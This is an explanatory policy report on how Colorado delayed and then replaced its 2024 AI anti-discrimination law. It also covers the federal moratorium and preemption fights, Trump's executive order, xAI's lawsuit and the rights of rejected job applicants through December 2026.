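Caldara thought the states should use their existing discrimination laws before writing special ones for AI. If he was right, a pause would have done consumers little harm. In Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), opponents of the moratorium also expected existing anti-discrimination laws and state attorneys general to become more important if the federal government did not oversee AI.

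Weiser's office overstated the danger when it said the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level", because federal civil-rights law would still have applied. Obernolte had also assured states that they could keep applying general consumer-protection laws.

Section 230 gave Weiser a reason not to rely on that assurance. The 1996 federal law protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. In late 2025, social media companies were citing it as a defence against states' lawsuits over harm to children's mental health, though Weiser thought Congress had passed it for very different purposes. He feared that a broad AI moratorium would let companies claim similar immunity. The fear was reasonable, because the House text did not clearly exempt general laws. A clear exemption would have met much of his objection.

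The House moratorium would not have replaced the rights that only AI laws provided, such as an applicant's right to learn that software had ranked her. The National Association of Attorneys General noted that most of the 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. It also listed state laws against deceptive AI-generated election material and against software that landlords use to set rents. Many of these laws had little to do with the paperwork that Polis complained about in Colorado, but the moratorium could have stopped states from enforcing them.

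### The Democrats' positions by late 2026

After President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, Senator Michael Bennet called it "a dangerous overreach of power" and said Congress "can and must" pass a bipartisan law (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, *Bennet Statement on President Trump's Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws*, 2025). Until it did, he wanted states to remain free to write their own "common-sense frameworks." He agreed with Weiser on the sequence of federal and state action, but did not say whether the eventual federal law should override the states.

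Phil Weiser and Michael Bennet were then competing for the Democratic nomination for governor. Weiser won the primary on June 30, 2026, despite Bennet's advantages in spending and name recognition (Paul, 2026, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*). On November 3, he easily defeated the Republican, Victor Marx (Paul, 2026, *Democrat Phil Weiser easily beats Republican Victor Marx*). Term limits prevented Polis, who supported the moratorium, from running again. Weiser, who led the attorneys general against it, will succeed him in early 2027.

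Hickenlooper won a second term the same day, and Democrats took control of the Senate. On November 16 he called for federal "safeguards and guardrails" on the most advanced AI models, comparing them to the rules for nuclear weapons and new aircraft. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that he also wanted American models to be the best in the world and questioned whether AI needed an unlimited ability to improve itself. He was now concerned with dangers quite different from biased hiring software, but he was still asking Congress to set the rules, as he had in May 2025.

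## Delaying and replacing Colorado's law, August 2025 to December 2026

H.R. 1 became law without the AI moratorium, but it gave Polis another chance to change Colorado's own AI law. H.R. 1 reduced the money available to the state, and in July 2025 Polis was considering a special legislative session to respond. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) noted that he could also use the session to make legislators reconsider the Colorado AI Act before it took effect on February 1, 2026. Polis called the session for August 21 and put the act on the agenda.

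### The special session

Robert Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, introduced SB 25B-004, which would have replaced the act's risk programmes and impact assessments with disclosure requirements. Companies would have had to tell people when an algorithm helped make a decision about them and what personal data it used. The bill would also have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for legal violations resulting from a system's use, so an injured person could have collected the full amount from either company.

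Business groups preferred a rival bill, HB 25B-1008, which relied mostly on existing law. It would have confirmed that the state's consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws applied to AI, and would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

A tentative agreement failed because negotiators could not settle who would be liable. An employer that buys screening software usually cannot see why it ranks one applicant below another, which is a reason to make the vendor share liability for a discriminatory result. Vendors did not want to pay for harm that a customer might have caused by misusing their product. After the agreement failed, Rodriguez removed everything from his bill except a new start date for the law, June 30, 2026, and Polis signed it on August 28.

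In May, Polis had asked for a delay until January 2027. The delay he got was less than half as long, but it gave legislators the whole 2026 regular session to try again.

### Trump's executive order

In early December 2025, supporters of the moratorium failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He set up a legal task force to challenge laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and he threatened to withhold broadband money from states that did not comply, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*.

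The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Trump wrote that the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results". The act did not require false results, and it counted only unlawful treatment or impact as discrimination. But the complaint had some basis, because a company might still have adjusted an accurate ranking to reduce differences between groups. Trump also objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", much as Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had in their June 2024 joint letter.

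Polis replied through a spokesperson the next day. Other Democrats were condemning the order, but in the remarks Colorado Politics printed, Polis criticised Congress and did not mention Trump. Nor did he repeat his call for a pause on state laws. He said he was "very frustrated by the lack of action in Congress" and called for a "comprehensive, nationwide regulatory structure" that would protect consumers and foster innovation. "The longer Congress dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see," he added.

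His frustration was reasonable. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, counted more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025, none of which passed. By late September the next Congress had more than 120 pending. But given that record, Congress might well have left a moratorium in place without writing national rules.

Polis also told Axios he was encouraged that Colorado could get its law right with a new bill in 2026. He hoped a bill could protect the state's broadband funding. Weiser wanted to fix the act too, but threatened to sue if the Trump administration withheld money. Rodriguez called Trump's attention "a feather in my cap".

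### The working group

By then Polis had set up an AI Policy Working Group to draft the fix. Unlike the earlier task force, this group had no legislators. Its participants included large technology companies, business associations, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, and they negotiated for six months.

Polis endorsed their proposal on March 17, 2026, and said the group supported it unanimously. According to *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (Marr, 2026), the proposal removed the detailed audit requirements but kept a version of the notices. A rejected job applicant could learn what kinds of data the software had used, correct her personal information, and request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The proposal moved the start date to January 1, 2027, the month Polis had asked for in 2025.

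It also offered a solution to the dispute that had ended the August talks. A developer would be liable for discriminatory results when a customer used its product as designed, but the customer would be liable if it had modified the product or used it in a way the developer had not intended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

### xAI's lawsuit

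On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the 2024 act. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by making developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. It also claimed that the act was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal protection. In December, xAI had sued over a California law on training data, but the trial court refused to suspend that law while the case went on, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

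The Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on April 24. This was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The department argued that the act "compels discrimination". It also challenged a clause that exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

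Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27. It covers the 2024 act and any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. The attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction. If enforcement resumes, the attorney general still cannot penalise companies for what they did in the meantime.

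xAI's lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to act before June 30, but it did not prompt the working group's proposal, which the group had published three weeks earlier.

### What the replacement law changed

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and the Senate passed it on May 7, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The combined vote in the two chambers was 91 to 7. Polis signed it on May 14, the day after the session ended.

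The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The comparison below draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) and Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

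| Duty or right | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replacement law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Deployers, with an exemption for some small ones | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
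| Developer's documentation for deployers | Training data, limitations and tests for discrimination | Training data categories, limitations, known harmful uses and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons and the AI's contribution | The decision, the AI's role and the person's rights, within 30 days |
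| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Chance to fix violations | A defence for companies that found and fixed their own | 60 days after a warning, until 2030, except for knowing or repeated violations |
| Division of liability for discrimination | No specific rule | According to each company's share of the fault |

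Only the attorney general can enforce either law. The new liability rule applies to lawsuits under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws. It does not make developers and deployers jointly liable, and it generally protects a developer whose customer used the software outside its intended purpose. It also voids contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to someone else.

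The new law imposes narrower duties than the 2024 act but may cover more software. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers call it significantly narrower. Marmor and colleagues argue that a program could now be covered merely because it checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range, whereas the 2024 act covered only systems that draw inferences from data. The new law excludes spreadsheets, spell-checkers and similar tools, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads those exclusions more broadly than Marmor and colleagues do.

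The law exempts several industries. Most health-care organisations are exempt from the main duties except in employment decisions, and insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms are treated as compliant. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that small companies have no general exemption. The law removed the one they had under the 2024 act, but it also removed the duties that exemption covered.

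Polis got most of the changes he had requested in his 2024 signing letter. The new law removed the heaviest paperwork and left discrimination to existing law, which answered his objection to a separate framework for AI. He did not get the change to appeals proposed in the joint letter of June 2024, because the new law kept human review by the company.

### Reactions to the compromise

The ACLU of Colorado, the disability coalition and other supporters of the working group's deal stood beside Polis at the signing. Rodriguez said the bill was one "that nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with", according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). He also told reporters that his 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive", as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)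 reports. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a cosponsor, presented the negotiations between businesses and consumer groups as a model for other legislation.

Polis's best-known remarks that day were about a different bill, which requires state agencies to review their regulations every five years. He said he was excited to be "lowering the cost of doing business in Colorado" and wanted the "minimum amount of regulation" needed for the best outcome. The Sum & Substance reports that he also linked the rewrite of the AI law to making the state more competitive.

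But EPIC, a national privacy group, complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the industries most likely to use such software, and still did not let people sue. The local groups' support for the compromise does not show that they thought it protected people as well as the original act.

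### A rejected applicant's rights

Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian, told a Senate committee that when she began a third career at 60, she applied for scientific-writing jobs and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her because she had too much experience and an unusual range of degrees. "SB 189 is not ideal," she said, but it "would have made a difference" to her because she could have asked for human review.

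Daily learned about the software from a coach. Under the new law, the employer would have had to notify her of it and, within 30 days of rejecting her, explain what part the software had played. Weiser's office added details in a draft published in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). An employer could not cite only its "internal standards or policies" to explain a rejection. If a score was one of the main reasons, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. It would also have to identify anything the software had inferred about Daily from her work history.

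The right to correct data would not have helped Daily much, because the data on her degrees and experience was apparently accurate and the law does not let applicants correct a system's opinions, predictions or scores. She would have needed the human review. The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, have the training and authority to change the decision, and not simply defer to the software.

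But an employer with thousands of applicants could argue that such a review was not commercially reasonable. The 2024 act had required only that review be technically feasible, which is much easier for an applicant to show. Daily could still have brought an age-discrimination claim under other laws, and the explanation might have helped her decide whether to do so.

### Polis's technology vetoes

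Polis also objected to state technology rules other than the AI act. In 2025 he vetoed SB 86, which would have imposed tougher rules on social media companies to protect children. Both chambers had passed it by more than two to one. He wrote that the bill would infringe on users' "speech, privacy and liberty rights", according to Axios' *Colorado governor aligns with Big Tech*. He also stopped a bipartisan bill by warning that he would veto it. That bill would have made websites check users' ages before showing sexually explicit material.

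The next year Polis vetoed 12 bills, the most in any of his eight years in office. Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026) reports that at least five of those vetoes favoured the technology industry. One of the vetoed bills would have limited the use of AI and data to set prices for consumers and wages for employees. He said it was too broad and would "capture innocuous uses of technology". The replacement law covers some decisions about pay. It gives workers information and a chance of review but does not limit how employers set wages.

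He also vetoed restrictions on automated driving systems in trucks and other commercial vehicles, saying they would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation". Another vetoed bill would have given social media companies 24 hours to respond to police warrants, a requirement he called too onerous. His two remaining vetoes blocked a 5% fee on purchases within video games and a ban on credit card fees on the tax portion of a sale.

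These reasons concern the content of the bills, and most would apply equally to a federal law, so a patchwork of state rules was only part of what worried Polis about technology regulation. He did accept some state rules on AI. In late May 2026 he signed the Chatbot Safety Act, which requires chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for responding to signs of suicide risk, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

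### The position in December 2026

The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser's office must adopt final rules before then. In August, the office asked the public which of two tests should determine what software the law covers. The choice could decide whether the law applies to some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

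The office published a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. It told businesses that it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise was not binding and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appeared. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) also complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the office had not estimated what the rules would cost. EPIC, by contrast, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility for harm.

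xAI's lawsuit may matter more than either complaint. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that the case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. The April order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction "after final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation" that replaced it.

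Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean 28 days after the new law, or June 11 at the latest. The wording can also mean 28 days after the final rules, which could put xAI's deadline in January 2027. Until the court rules on that request, companies will have duties under the new law that the attorney general cannot enforce.

When Weiser succeeds Polis as governor in January 2027, days after the law takes effect, the next attorney general will take over the rules and the lawsuit.

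Congress has yet to decide whether to preempt state AI laws. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

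The draft was closer than the 2025 moratorium to what Polis had asked for, because it was shorter and came with federal rules. But those rules dealt with catastrophic risks from advanced models, whereas Polis had asked for national consumer protections. Colorado's replacement law mostly governs how companies use software to make decisions about people, so the draft would probably have left much of it in force. Polis's latest known comments on preemption are from December 2025.

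House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Trump administration continued its own campaign against state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a proposal the administration issued in July still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after Polis had signed the ban's repeal.

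Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The new majorities will probably demand stronger federal protections in return for overriding state laws, though Trump could veto what they pass. In early December, a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption at an event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
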